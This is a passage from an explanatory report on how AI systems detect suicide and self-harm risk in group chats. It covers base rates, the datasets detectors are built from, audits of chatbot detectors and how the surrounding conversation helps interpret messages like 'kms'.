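| Jokes flagged | 45 | about 50 |
| Precision | 64% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It flags nearly the same number of jokes in each, but the right-hand column has far fewer disclosures to find. The share of alarms that are false therefore rises from about one in three when 10 percent of the messages are serious to about six in seven when 1 percent are. If the detector's makers had tested it on 500 disclosures and 500 jokes, they would have measured a precision of 94 percent and might have expected the same in Ben's chat.

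The right-hand column may be closer to everyday use. The 10 percent from Instagram excludes irrelevant matches, which two people removed by hand, and it comes from participants selected for having had unsafe conversations. In an ordinary group, a smaller share of the messages matched by a word list would be serious, though a detector should easily reject some of the irrelevant matches, like "buddies".

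The assumed error rates are close to those Burnap and colleagues measured. Their classifier had a recall of 74 percent for possible intent and a precision of 64 percent, on tweets of which 13 percent were serious. In 1,000 such tweets it would catch about 97 of the 130 serious ones and wrongly flag about 53 of the other 870, or 6 percent.

If it had made errors at that rate all year, it would have produced more than 110,000 false positives, but it labeled only 108,195 tweets as possible intent in total. The error rate must have been lower over the year than in the tests, but these figures don't show how many of the 108,195 were real.

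A separate check gave a better result. Given a yes-or-no choice, online workers agreed with the classifier on 240 of the 282 tweets (85 percent) it had marked as suicidal, although the researchers had again left out tweets that the workers couldn't agree on. The workers also saw just the text, so their agreement shows only that the tweets sounded suicidal to strangers.

### Screening every message

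An assistant could run its detector on every message instead of only those that match the word list. The base rate would then fall much further, because most messages in any group are about everyday things like dinner and lifts.

As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 203 imminent-risk sub-conversations in the Instagram donations contained one message that a detector needed to catch. Those messages would be about one in 35,000 of the seven million. A detector with 80 percent recall would find 162 of them. If it also flagged 5 percent of the other messages, it would raise about 350,000 false alarms, or more than 2,000 for each one it caught.

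A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is too pessimistic here, since no competent detector would flag one in twenty everyday messages. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026), which later trained a classifier on the same conversations, counted 35,963 messages in the 2,019 sub-conversations. So only about one message in 200 belonged to a conversation that used this language.

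If the detector wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 overall, the false alarms would drop to 7,000, but only about 2 percent of its alarms would be right. Even if the search had found only a tenth of the real disclosures, that share would still be about 19 percent. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has an illness, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

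For Ben's friends, the rate per message matters less than how often the assistant interrupts. If the four of them send 200 messages a day, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 will raise a false alarm about every five days, or 73 times a year. At the rate estimated from Instagram, the group would make about two real disclosures a year.

Filtering messages by keyword first avoids many of these false alarms, but it can hide a drop in recall. If a quarter of disclosures contain none of the listed words, a detector that catches 80 percent of the disclosures it receives will catch only 60 percent of all disclosures. Chi's "grey week incoming lol" contains nothing such a list would match, so it would never reach the detector.

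## How self-harm detectors are built, and why group talk misleads them

These calculations took the detector's error rates as given, but those rates depend on how closely the messages it judges resemble the text its makers built it from. That text usually comes from support forums, helplines and chatbot conversations, where people write very differently from how Ben writes to his friends.

### Building a detector

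Developers of self-harm detectors collect text and label each piece as risky or harmless. They then either train a model on the labeled examples or write instructions for a general-purpose language model. Finally, they choose a threshold for flagging text.

The simplest detectors use a list of words. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field's early methods in *Suicidal Ideation Detection* and gave "kill", "depressed" and "feel alone" as typical entries. Such a list is quick to make, but it matches "that film left me so depressed" as readily as a real disclosure.

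A trained model learns from examples which combinations of words tend to go with risk. Ji and colleagues warned that some models may pick up only statistical cues without understanding what the writer intends. If the risky examples are mostly longer than the harmless ones, for instance, the model may treat length as a sign of risk.

Having experts label every post is expensive, so some researchers label posts by where they appeared. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) used 231,998 Reddit posts. They treated the half from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum, as suicidal and the half from r/teenagers, a general forum, as harmless. This rule mislabels a post asking r/SuicideWatch how to help a friend as suicidal, and a post disclosing suicidal thoughts on r/teenagers as harmless.

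A small language model called BERT, trained on these posts, reached an F1 score of 97 percent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. BERT can therefore tell the two forums apart, but the score is much weaker evidence that it can tell a suicide joke from a disclosure, because most posts on a general forum for teenagers are presumably neither.

A large language model needs no training of this kind, but its makers still have to tell it how readily to assume risk. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, three sets of instructions: to make a balanced professional judgment, to be skeptical and require strong evidence, or to be cautious and assume risk by default. They tested all three on the Reddit posts and on 1,605 artificial posts that only hint at suicidal thoughts.

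| Instructions | Suicidal Reddit posts caught | Harmless Reddit posts flagged | Hints caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 85% | about 14% | 52% |
| Skeptical | 90% | about 15% | 56% |
| Cautious | almost 100% | about 82% | 99% |

The middle column is calculated from the paper's recall and F1 scores because the paper doesn't report it. With the cautious instructions, recall was 99.98 percent and F1 was 71 percent, which implies a precision of 55 percent. Since half the test set was suicidal and half was harmless, GPT-5 must have flagged roughly four in five of the harmless posts.

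Changing the instructions therefore had much the same effect as moving a threshold, but less predictably. The skeptical version caught slightly more real cases than the balanced one, though its wording suggests it would catch fewer. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, caught at least 94 percent of the hints under all three sets of instructions. Newer models may respond differently, so developers would have to repeat this kind of test whenever they changed models.

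Song and colleagues' detector combines the two approaches. BERT scores every post, and its decision stands if the post is short and BERT is confident. All other posts go to a second stage. In one version, three copies of a large language model, each with a different set of instructions, vote on the post, and BERT breaks ties.

This design scored about 98 percent on the Reddit posts and 99.8 percent on the hints. The second score is less impressive than it looks, because all 1,605 of those posts count as suicidal, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent.

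The design could also work badly in a group chat, where nearly every message is short. BERT's label would be final whenever its confidence score was high, so the larger models, which are more likely to recognize a joke, would process only the remaining messages.

### What the usual sources leave out

People post on a support forum to talk about their distress, and they explain themselves because their readers are strangers. Posts in the Reddit dataset average 168 tokens (words or parts of words). Ben's friends already know about his driving test, so he needs only a few words.

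Helpline data has better labels but the same problem. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German text helpline for young people. Each session contained everything one person aged 14 to 25 wrote during a counseling chat, which usually lasted no more than two hours. Three raters trained in the Columbia scale labeled the sessions and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

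The resulting model correctly sorted 79 percent of sessions into three categories: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and more advanced risk such as a plan or an attempt. But more than half of the sessions involved suicidal thoughts or behavior, a far higher share than in ordinary chat. Thomas and colleagues had also excluded sessions that were too brief to assess, which would likely rule out a lone three-letter message.

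They also found that the model's estimate of risk rose with features such as references to oneself, negation, low self-esteem and absolutist words (like "always" and "never"). People in despair plausibly write this way to a helpline, but so does someone in Ben's group who writes "I never win anything, I'm useless" after a game of cards.

In *Just a Scratch*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with joking directly. Their dataset, SHINES, contains 4,206 posts from Reddit forums about mental health and self-harm, plus 1,000 that ChatGPT wrote. In each post, annotators marked phrases that mentioned self-harm casually and phrases that showed serious intent. The researchers also compiled a guide to what 100 emojis can mean in this setting. The face with tears of joy, for example, usually accompanies a casual mention but can hide pain.

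This extra information helped Llama 3, a fairly small open model. Its F1 score was 0.74 with no training on the task, 0.83 after ordinary training, and 0.88 when it also learned to find the two kinds of phrase and had the emoji guide. When Ghosh and colleagues moved or swapped emojis in a fifth of the training posts that had them, the score fell by 2.5 percent. Thomas and colleagues removed special characters, probably including emojis, from their helpline chats, so their model may have lost some useful evidence.

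SHINES has a serious weakness for Ben's case, though, because all 2,707 of its harmless posts contain a casual mention, compared with only 34 of its 2,499 self-harm posts. A model trained on it can learn that a joke almost rules out risk. But on Instagram, most participants' conversations contained both joking and serious talk, and Ben's night message might be both.

The jokes are also unusually easy to recognize. In a sample post that annotators labeled harmless, the writer complains about spilling coffee on a keyboard, jokes about self-harm, and then assures readers that it is all in good fun. Ben doesn't explain his jokes to his friends. The posts also average 206 words, and the researchers removed very short ones, so a message like "kms" would probably have been excluded.

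Hopeful language can mislead these models in the same way as jokes. In one test post, the writer was struggling with self-harm again but included hashtags about recovery. Llama 3 recognized the risk, but two models designed for mental-health text called the post harmless, citing its hopeful language.

Conversations with a chatbot are closer to group chats in that they are informal and go back and forth. But they have only one human writer, who is always addressing the chatbot, so a detector built on them doesn't need to identify who "I" is or who a message is for.

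Training detectors on real group chats is the obvious solution, but someone has to label the messages. Ji and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to detect suicidal ideation in private chat rooms that relied on a coordinator in each room to label members' posts, but they concluded that this would be practical in very few settings. Ben's friends could probably label his messages better than any researcher, but even they don't know what he meant at 1:40 am, and they would have to agree to do the labeling.

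### One evening in Ben's group

The studies above didn't test such detectors on group chats, so the errors described here are inferences from how the detectors work. Suppose the four friends are playing an online football game one Friday, and the assistant's detector scores each message separately.

Ana loses the ball and writes "kms" ("kill myself"). A word-list detector flags the message. A model trained on helpline chats might flag it too, because people in those chats who talked about killing themselves usually meant it.

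Dev then writes: my sister just texted "I can't live like this anymore", the wifi's down again. The "I" is his sister, who is only complaining about the internet. In a helpline session, "I" is nearly always the person who needs help, so a model trained on such sessions may flag Dev as at risk. Quotation marks are a clue, but people often leave them out, especially when quoting song lyrics. If his sister had been serious, concern would be warranted, but the assistant might offer help to Dev instead of her.

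Ben scores an own goal and Chi writes "kys" ("kill yourself"). People who contact a helpline have little reason to say this to the counselor, so a model trained on helpline conversations will have seen few examples of it. The model may flag Chi as suicidal when she is insulting Ben. Between these friends, the insult is harmless. If Chi had been bullying Ben for weeks, Ben would be the one to worry about, and a risk score attached to Chi wouldn't show that.

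After the game, Chi and Dev go back to a fantasy story they have been making up together. Chi writes, as her character, "tell my brother I loved him, I won't see the morning". Everyone in the group knows it is fiction because Dev announced the start of the story twenty minutes earlier. A detector that sees only Chi's message could reasonably classify it as a goodbye.

Suppose Dev asks the group chat who is going to finish the pizza. Before anyone answers, Ana asks Ben how he's feeling about his driving test. Ben then answers Dev's question with "can't do it anymore, I'm done". If the detector also looked at the message just before Ben's, it would pair his answer with Ana's question, and he would seem more desperate than if it had read his message alone. More context helps only if the detector can work out which messages belong together.

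Slang causes both missed warnings and false alarms. A detector built before "unalive" became common may miss it. A phrase that was once fairly serious can become a common joke, and the detector will keep scoring it as serious until someone retrains it. Retraining on other people's messages won't help with slang that only one group uses, like "grey week".

Ben's night message, "kms fr this time", refers back to an earlier time, when he presumably didn't mean it. A detector that scores this message without the afternoon one can't determine whether "this time" is part of a running joke or a sign that something has changed.

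### Why "kms" is weaker evidence among friends

Suppose Ben types "kms" in a private chat with an assistant one evening and in a group chat with his friends on another. It is reasonable to worry more about the first message, even if he is equally likely to be suicidal on both evenings.

As in Ana's calculation, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often Ben would write the message if he were suicidal than if he weren't. In an invented example, a suicidal Ben writes "kms" on 10 percent of evenings, whether to an assistant or to his friends. If he isn't suicidal, he writes it to his friends on 2 percent of evenings, but to an assistant on only 0.1 percent, because he has no one there to amuse. The message is then 100 times as likely if he is suicidal as if he isn't when he writes to the assistant, but only 5 times as likely when he writes to his friends.

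If the chance that he is suicidal was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, it rises to about 9 percent when he writes to the assistant and 0.5 percent when he writes to his friends. A detector built on one-on-one data might have learned something like the 9 percent figure. If its makers use it in group chats without adjusting it, its score for the same three letters could be about 18 times too high.

The gap between the two settings would be even wider if Ben told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that he hid from his friends, as the woman NPR reported on did.

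But people also vent to chatbots. Someone who has spent three hours trying to fix a spreadsheet may well type "kms" to the assistant helping them. If that is common, the settings differ much less than in the example.

The argument may also be wrong for plain statements. Few people write "I've been thinking about suicide" to their friends as a joke, and it takes more courage to say it to three people than to a machine, so the sentence could be at least as strong evidence in a group.

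Testing any of this would require messages from the same people in both settings and a separate measure of whether they were suicidal when they wrote them. The datasets above either cover only one setting or don't compare the two, so at most they support the direction of the argument and can't show the size of the difference.

### Humor can also hide risk

Most of these errors so far have been false positives, but joking can also make a detector underestimate what someone has expressed, as suicide memes show.

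FigSIM, a dataset Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, contains 1,049 memes posted between 2018 and 2022 on r/SuicideMeme, a Reddit forum for jokes about suicide. Two annotators labeled most of them independently, using categories based on the Columbia scale, and a third person settled disagreements. They also recorded whether each meme used irony, a metaphor or a pun, and found that only 146 used none of these.

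Even trained annotators found the memes hard to judge. They agreed on severity 72 percent of the time, with a kappa score of 0.65. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The score for figurative language was 0.56, so they agreed less on whether a meme was ironic than on how suicidal it was.

Chen and colleagues then ran the memes through three moderation systems, which companies use to find content that may break their rules. The table shows how often each system flagged a meme specifically for suicide or self-harm.

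| Severity expressed in the meme | Memes | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Wish to be dead | 189 | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 339 | 62% | 39% | 48% |
| Planning | 163 | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Attempt | 167 | 66% | 43% | 58% |
| Death by suicide | 30 | 63% | 33% | 50% |

All three systems flagged memes about planning suicide more often than memes that expressed only a wish to be dead. But OpenAI's system and Llama Guard each missed about half of the planning memes. Microsoft's Azure was the most sensitive overall, yet it flagged slightly fewer memes that expressed a wish to be dead than memes that the annotators judged to have no suicidal content.

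Azure also scores each item's self-harm severity from 0 to 7. It tended to give figurative memes lower scores than other memes with the same severity label, so a joking format seems to have lowered the score for equally severe suicidal content.

The labels describe what a meme expresses, and whoever posted it may have been fine, so these percentages aren't recall or false positive rates for people at risk. A moderation system may also be right not to flag a meme about planning, since it is built to find harmful content. A meme in the "None" row still came from a forum about suicide, so flagging it is more understandable than flagging an ordinary group message.

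General-purpose models did better at judging severity, but still made many mistakes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an average F1 score of 72 percent across five severity categories after seeing six labeled examples. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 67 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 63 percent. Claude was the best at identifying figurative language, at 70 percent. Llama 3.2 Vision returned refusals instead of labels for some memes, so anyone using it as a detector would need a way to handle unlabeled messages. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

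Gemini tended to rate the more severe memes too low, especially figurative ones. It appears to have made 55 errors, underestimating severity in 29 of the 48 that involved ironic memes and 3 of the 7 others. Seven is too few for a reliable comparison, but Chen and colleagues also found that the underestimation persisted when models had correctly recognized the figurative language.

That is a problem for any assistant that first checks whether a message is a joke and looks no further if it is. It could correctly recognize that the "lol" in Ben's night message was joking and still underestimate what he was telling his friends.

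### A detector at work in a therapy chatbot

Test sets like these can't show how a detector performs in everyday use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the users had agreed to share their conversations for research.

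Ash's detector works in two steps. The first model converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might indicate risk. Its makers tuned it to catch as many risky messages as possible, so it also flags many harmless ones. A slower language model then reviews the flagged messages and rejects flags that look wrong. If it confirms the risk, the app shows the user a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also detect risk on its own and recommend a crisis line in its reply, even if the detector misses the message.

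To find out what the detector missed, Stamatis and colleagues had another language model, the "judge", read each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge flagged but the detector didn't.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times out of four the judge had to flag one | At least 1 | At least 3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
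| Also caught by the detector | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |

The detector had therefore missed 80 confirmed cases. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them, but in the other 3, all about self-harm, the user got none. Clinicians didn't check the 456 conversations that both the judge and the detector had flagged. Even if all of those were real, the detector on its own would have caught only 85 percent of the cases the audit found (456 out of 536).

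The two months also show how much a threshold affects the people who handle the flags. In September, 84 percent of the conversations clinicians read contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians couldn't keep up, so the researchers raised the threshold, and in December the share fell to 49 percent.

The study's published false positive rate measures the judge's errors, not those of the detector that Ash's users encounter. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had rated them and found 6 that contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594. Its false positive rate was 0.8 percent, but nearly half of its flags were wrong because real cases were rare.

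The chatbot had also given crisis resources in all 6 conversations, but with so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 54 percent.

The judge's written instructions cover exaggeration in unusual detail. They warn that false positives harm users by making them feel misunderstood and damaging their trust. They list "This is killing me" and "I could die of embarrassment" as expressions not to flag, and tell the judge to determine whether someone wants to escape a situation or to stop existing. In ambiguous cases, the judge should lean toward flagging if there is a worrying pattern and against it otherwise.

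These rules would probably clear Ben's afternoon message, which is plainly about the driving test. They are less helpful with his message that night. A single ambiguous remark without supporting context isn't enough for a flag, but a goodbye that sounds final is a warning sign, and "you guys are great" might be one. Under the instructions, a clear denial, such as "I would never actually do it", is also strong evidence of safety unless there are signs of planning or escalation. A "relax, I was kidding" from Ben might have the same effect, even if he had been serious.

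The judge also has much more context than a group assistant would, because it reads the whole conversation and summaries of the user's earlier sessions. One Ash user had explained a private code in which colors and shapes stood for thoughts of suicide and self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the detector missed it, but the chatbot recognized it and provided crisis resources. An assistant in Ben's group might need the same kind of history to understand "grey week", but Chi may never have explained the phrase in writing.

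### Testing a chatbot's response

Even with a perfect detector, the assistant could still respond badly. VERA-MH is a public test of how chatbots recognize and respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether the test's automated scores agree with clinicians' ratings. Most of the team, including the clinicians who did the rating, worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the test.

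One language model played a person seeking support, and another was the chatbot being tested. The researchers used ten invented people, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate and who differed in how openly they talked about it. In total, these invented people had 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Raters judged whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, directed the person to human help, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI.

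The clinicians agreed well with one another, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the automated judge scored 0.81 against their consensus. But the clinicians rated the realism of the simulated people's communication at an average of 2.9 out of 5, and the openness the clinicians perceived matched what the researchers had specified in only 37 percent of ratings. This mismatch matters for a message like Ben's, because people who disclose indirectly are the hardest to recognize.

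The conditions that Bentley and colleagues varied don't include joking or group conversation. Every simulated person talks to the chatbot alone, so a good score doesn't show that a chatbot can tell Ana's "kms" from a disclosure or respond sensibly in front of her friends. The scoring also reflects that setting. A chatbot that overlooks risk gets the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", while one that sees risk where there is none gets the middle rating, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". In a private conversation the user can correct a false alarm, but in a group, other people have already seen it.

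According to the automated judge, the chatbots failed to establish whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe in half of the test's 90 conversations. This weakness would matter in any setting, because asking is the most direct way to resolve an ambiguous message, and these chatbots often didn't ask even in one-on-one conversations.

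## What the rest of the chat can settle

Before anyone asks Ben what he meant, an assistant can find clues in what happened just before he wrote, how his friends replied and how he usually talks. Qadir and colleagues measured how much the surrounding messages help, using the Instagram conversations that Ali and colleagues had labeled.

### One message, then the whole exchange

Qadir and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to sort text into three classes. "Self" covered people disclosing their own suicidal thoughts or self-harm, "other" covered talk about someone else's, and "hyperbole" covered exaggeration and jokes. The model first sorted single messages, then whole sub-conversations, typically 15 to 20 messages long, including replies.

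The model was right 99 percent of the time when it only had to separate messages about suicide or self-harm from other messages. When it had to sort them into the three classes, its accuracy rose from 89 percent on single messages to 91 percent on whole exchanges. The change varied widely by class.

| Class | Recall, single messages | Recall, whole exchanges | Precision, single messages | Precision, whole exchanges |
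|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 73% | 79% | 86% | 83% |
| Other | 78% | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| Hyperbole | 97% | 94% | 90% | 94% |

For every 100 real disclosures, the model caught 73 from single messages and mislabeled about 12 other items as disclosures. With the whole exchange, it caught 79 and mislabeled about 16. Six more disclosures for about four more false positives is a reasonable tradeoff, but not very different from what lowering a threshold would do.

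The surrounding messages helped the model most in recognizing talk about other people. In one exchange, a participant wrote that suicide is not the answer. The model classed a message from the exchange as a personal disclosure when given that message alone, but the rest made clear that two people were discussing the death of someone one of them had known. Context was much more useful for determining whose trouble it was than whether the trouble was real.

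The rest of the chat sometimes showed whether a message was serious. One participant wrote about wanting to die, and the model classified the message as hyperbole, but the friend's replies changed that classification. The friend expressed disbelief that the participant had to deal with this every day, then begged them not to do it. People don't normally plead with someone they think is exaggerating, and "every day" suggests that the friend already knew about the problem.

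In another exchange, the model made the opposite mistake, flagging a risk when someone asked whether the participant had just injured themselves. The question came with a long burst of "HAHAHA", and the participant soon explained that it was food, not an injury. Qadir and colleagues credit the laughter with correcting the model. The explanation was probably at least as important, since people also laugh when they are nervous.

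The paper also breaks down 83 errors. In 39, the model classified a self-disclosure as hyperbole, and in 15 it classified hyperbole as a self-disclosure. The rest involved talk about other people. Some of the 39 may reflect doubtful labels, but the imbalance is plausible because hyperbole was the most common class, and training on such data biases a model toward predicting it.

### How far to trust the two-point gain

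The paper's text gives 1,262 sub-conversations of self-disclosure and 498 of hyperbole, but its table of class sizes reverses the two numbers. The table is almost certainly right, because Ali and colleagues had found 1,259 cases of exaggeration and joking in the same material.

A more serious doubt is whether the test set was separate from the training data. To get more training examples, Qadir and colleagues created altered copies of the conversations by swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, or translating them into German and back, which raised the total from 2,019 to 4,106. They describe the copies as additions to the training data and say that they held the test set out completely. But they also call the 4,106 their final dataset and describe splitting "the dataset" into training, validation and test portions. If they made the copies before the split, the test set may have included reworded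 versions of training conversations, which would make the model's scores too high.

The number of errors is weak evidence that this happened. A model that is right about 90 percent of the time makes 83 errors on roughly 830 items, which is close to a fifth of the enlarged dataset (821 items) and far more than a fifth of the original (404). But the single-message test may have used a different number of items, and the breakdown may not include every error.

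The gain is also small in absolute terms. A fifth of the 498 self-disclosures is about 100, so a six-point rise in recall would mean catching about six more. The paper's results include no margin of error for the difference.

An assistant in a live chat would also have less context than this model did. The model read each exchange to its end, including replies that arrived after the worrying message. When Ben sends his message, there are no replies yet, and an assistant can see them only by waiting.

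### Five cues and the afternoon message

Useful cues in a group chat differ in what they can show. For the afternoon message, suppose Ben often writes "kms" after a bad day.

| Cue | What it can show | "failed my driving test AGAIN kms" |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | What upset the writer, and whether it fits an ordinary complaint | He has just failed a test, and the message mentions it |
| Friends' replies | How people who know the writer understood the message | Ana answers "LMAO" |
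| The writer's habits | Whether this wording is unusual for this person | He writes it after most bad days |
| A clarification | What the writer says they meant | None so far |
| A change of tone or hour | Whether the writer is behaving differently from usual | It is 4 pm, and he sounds as annoyed as he usually does |

Four of the five favor exaggeration and the other is missing, so the assistant has good reason to leave this message alone.

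A triggering event is often the easiest cue to find because people tend to mention it in the same message, but a model may not use it. Qadir and colleagues' model mistook 15 exaggerations for disclosures, including one from someone who wrote "i literally wanna kms" after an embarrassing exchange with a person they had been messaging. The topic can also change what a word means. When members of one group chat complained about having to do "suicides" on the track, they meant a sprinting drill.

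Friends' replies can suggest either a real crisis or a joke. Qadir and colleagues used other software to score each exchange for empathy, toxicity, politeness, humor and hate speech, then tested how strongly each score differed between the three classes. Empathy separated the classes best, with an F statistic of 369, compared with 145 for toxicity and 19 for humor. (A larger F means that the class averages are further apart relative to the variation within each class.) Self-disclosures tended to have the most empathetic language, some of it from the people disclosing and some from friends trying to comfort them. An assistant may therefore learn more from whether people in the chat are being kind than from whether they are being funny.

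To use the writer's habits, the assistant has to remember them and attribute them to the right person. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory with artificial group conversations, including questions about terms that mean different things to different people. It concluded that memory for several users is "far from solved", because current systems lose details of wording and who was replying to whom when they store a conversation. An assistant with this weakness might remember that someone in the group often writes "kms" but not that it was Ben, or forget what Chi means by "grey week".

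Knowing the person is a better guide than group averages. In the Instagram data, male participants' conversations contained more hyperbole than expected, and nonbinary participants' conversations contained more self-disclosure. These differences are between large sets of conversations, so they are no reason to take a particular boy less seriously.

A clarification is usually the strongest cue, and its details matter. If Ben followed up with "ugh, next slot isn't till March", it would show he was thinking about the test and planning to retake it. A bare "jk", like the "lol" in his night message, carries less information.

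The tone or hour of a message is informative only when compared with the sender's habits. A message at 1:40 am is unusual from someone who normally stops writing at eleven, but routine from someone who works nights. Qadir and colleagues worked from the text of the messages, so their results can't show whether knowing the hour helps. They found that tentative words, such as "maybe" and "if", helped a second model identify personal disclosures. If Ben, who normally complains in capitals, began writing tentatively, the change might be worth noticing.

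### Why the cues don't simply add up

An assistant could easily become overconfident by counting each cue as separate evidence. Suppose one in ten "kms" messages is serious. Suppose also that an obvious mishap comes before 60 percent of exaggerations and 15 percent of disclosures, and that friends laugh at 50 percent of exaggerations and 10 percent of disclosures. These numbers are invented.

1. Before the assistant considers any cue, the odds that the message is serious are 1 to 9, or 10 percent.
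2. The mishap is four times as common with exaggerations as with disclosures, so the odds fall to 1 to 36, or 2.7 percent.
3. The laugh is five times as common, so the odds seem to fall to 1 to 180, or 0.6 percent.

The third step is wrong. Ana laughed partly because of the driving test, and might well have laughed even if Ben had been serious. Suppose that when a message mentions an obvious mishap, friends laugh at 40 percent of serious disclosures and still at 50 percent of exaggerations. Her laugh then adds little to the reassurance the test already gave. It lowers the odds that Ben is serious only from 1:36 to 1:45, a probability of 2.2 percent.

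A reply is more useful when the friend knows something that isn't in the chat. If Dev had written "he's next to me eating chips, he's fine", he would have been reporting what he could see, which is separate evidence and much more useful than another "LMAO".

### Facebook's use of friends' comments

In March 2017, Facebook began scanning posts and comments in the United States for signs that a user might be suicidal, according to Fortune's *How Facebook Plans to Use Artificial Intelligence to Help Prevent Suicide* (2017), a Reuters report. The software looked for worrying phrases and for friends' replies such as "Are you ok?" and "Can I help?", and it alerted a specialist team of employees when it found a possible case. BetaNews' *Facebook launches AI-powered suicide detection tool* (2017) quotes the company as saying that such comments "can be strong indicators". In November 2017, Facebook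 announced an expansion to other countries, but not to the European Union, where privacy law was an obstacle.

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) describes a tool that directed the employees reviewing these cases to the points in a video where viewers' comments, reactions and reports increased.

Facebook published further accounts of these tools in 2018. *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (Facebook, 2018) explains that the tools are based partly on the idea that people in distress benefit from hearing from those who care about them. Catherine Card, then a director of product management, wrote another account, *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (2018). In 2021 the company added a note to Card's account warning that the information might be outdated, so none of this should be taken as a description of how Facebook works now.

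Treating replies like "are you ok?" as a warning sign makes sense, because friends who ask have often noticed something that a stranger would miss. Facebook disclosed few technical details, so it is harder to know how well this worked. The cue can bring help sooner to a person whose friends are already worried, but it does nothing if nobody replies to the message.

The same words would also need more interpretation in a group chat. Ana might write "are you ok??" to tease Ben about scoring an own goal. Facebook could pass an uncertain case to trained reviewers whom users didn't see, but an assistant in the group may have nobody to pass it to.

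### Working out who is talking to whom

An assistant can use any of these cues only if it knows who wrote each message, whom it was for and which earlier message it answers. Suppose Dev posts a video of a dog falling off a sofa a few seconds after Ben's afternoon message, and then Ana writes "LMAO". If she is laughing at the dog, her reply is not evidence about Ben.

Messaging apps attach a name to every message, which should make the writer easy to identify, but most assistants are designed for one user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when an assistant built for one user begins to involve other people. It notes that standard chat formats put everything humans write into a single "user" role, and that training teaches models to respond to that one user. Developers who put such a model in Ben's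 group therefore have to write the four names into the text and hope that the model keeps them apart. One problem the review describes is an assistant treating another person's speech as its main user's own, which in Ben's group could mean attributing Ana's distress to Ben.

Finding out which message answers which is harder. Researchers call this disentanglement, and they usually have a model decide whether each message starts a new conversation or continues an earlier one. *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to improve the instructions and chat layout given to another, Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so it can process private chats without sending them to an outside company.

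On 5,000 messages from a technical help channel, the best version scored 84.8 percent on a measure of how well its conversations overlapped with the real ones. It was much worse at recovering whole conversations with no message missing or misplaced, where its F1 score was 43 percent. The best older systems, which don't use large language models, reached about 52 percent. Takada and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, clearly outperformed the older systems, so a group assistant that uses a large model may do better.

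The assistant can use a cue like Ana's laugh without getting the whole conversation right. It only needs to link one reply to one message, and the right message is usually close by. In another part of the same technical chat, 95 percent of replies came within 17 messages of the one they answered.

Conversations among friends may be harder to follow than requests for technical help. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) found that language models could link questions to answers but struggled with subtle changes of subject and interrupted remarks. Socially closer groups tended to interleave their ideas more, which made the threads more ambiguous. The reply button in many apps removes the ambiguity when people use it.

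Models are still poor at telling who a remark is addressed to when several people are talking. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, tested them on recordings of ten four-person meetings. For each remark, a model had to choose one participant, the group, or nobody in particular. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given sound, video and a transcript, was right 55.7 percent of the time, and Qwen3-14B, given only the transcript, was right 52.3 percent of the time. Always answering "group" would have scored 47.6 percent.

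People found the task difficult too. On a smaller set of 347 remarks, participants were right 66.6 percent of the time and Gemini 61.4 percent. The participants weren't native English speakers, so native speakers might have done better. When the researchers removed the earlier conversation, Gemini fell to 38.3 percent on this set. This is good evidence that a detector scoring one message at a time will often misjudge who a message is for.

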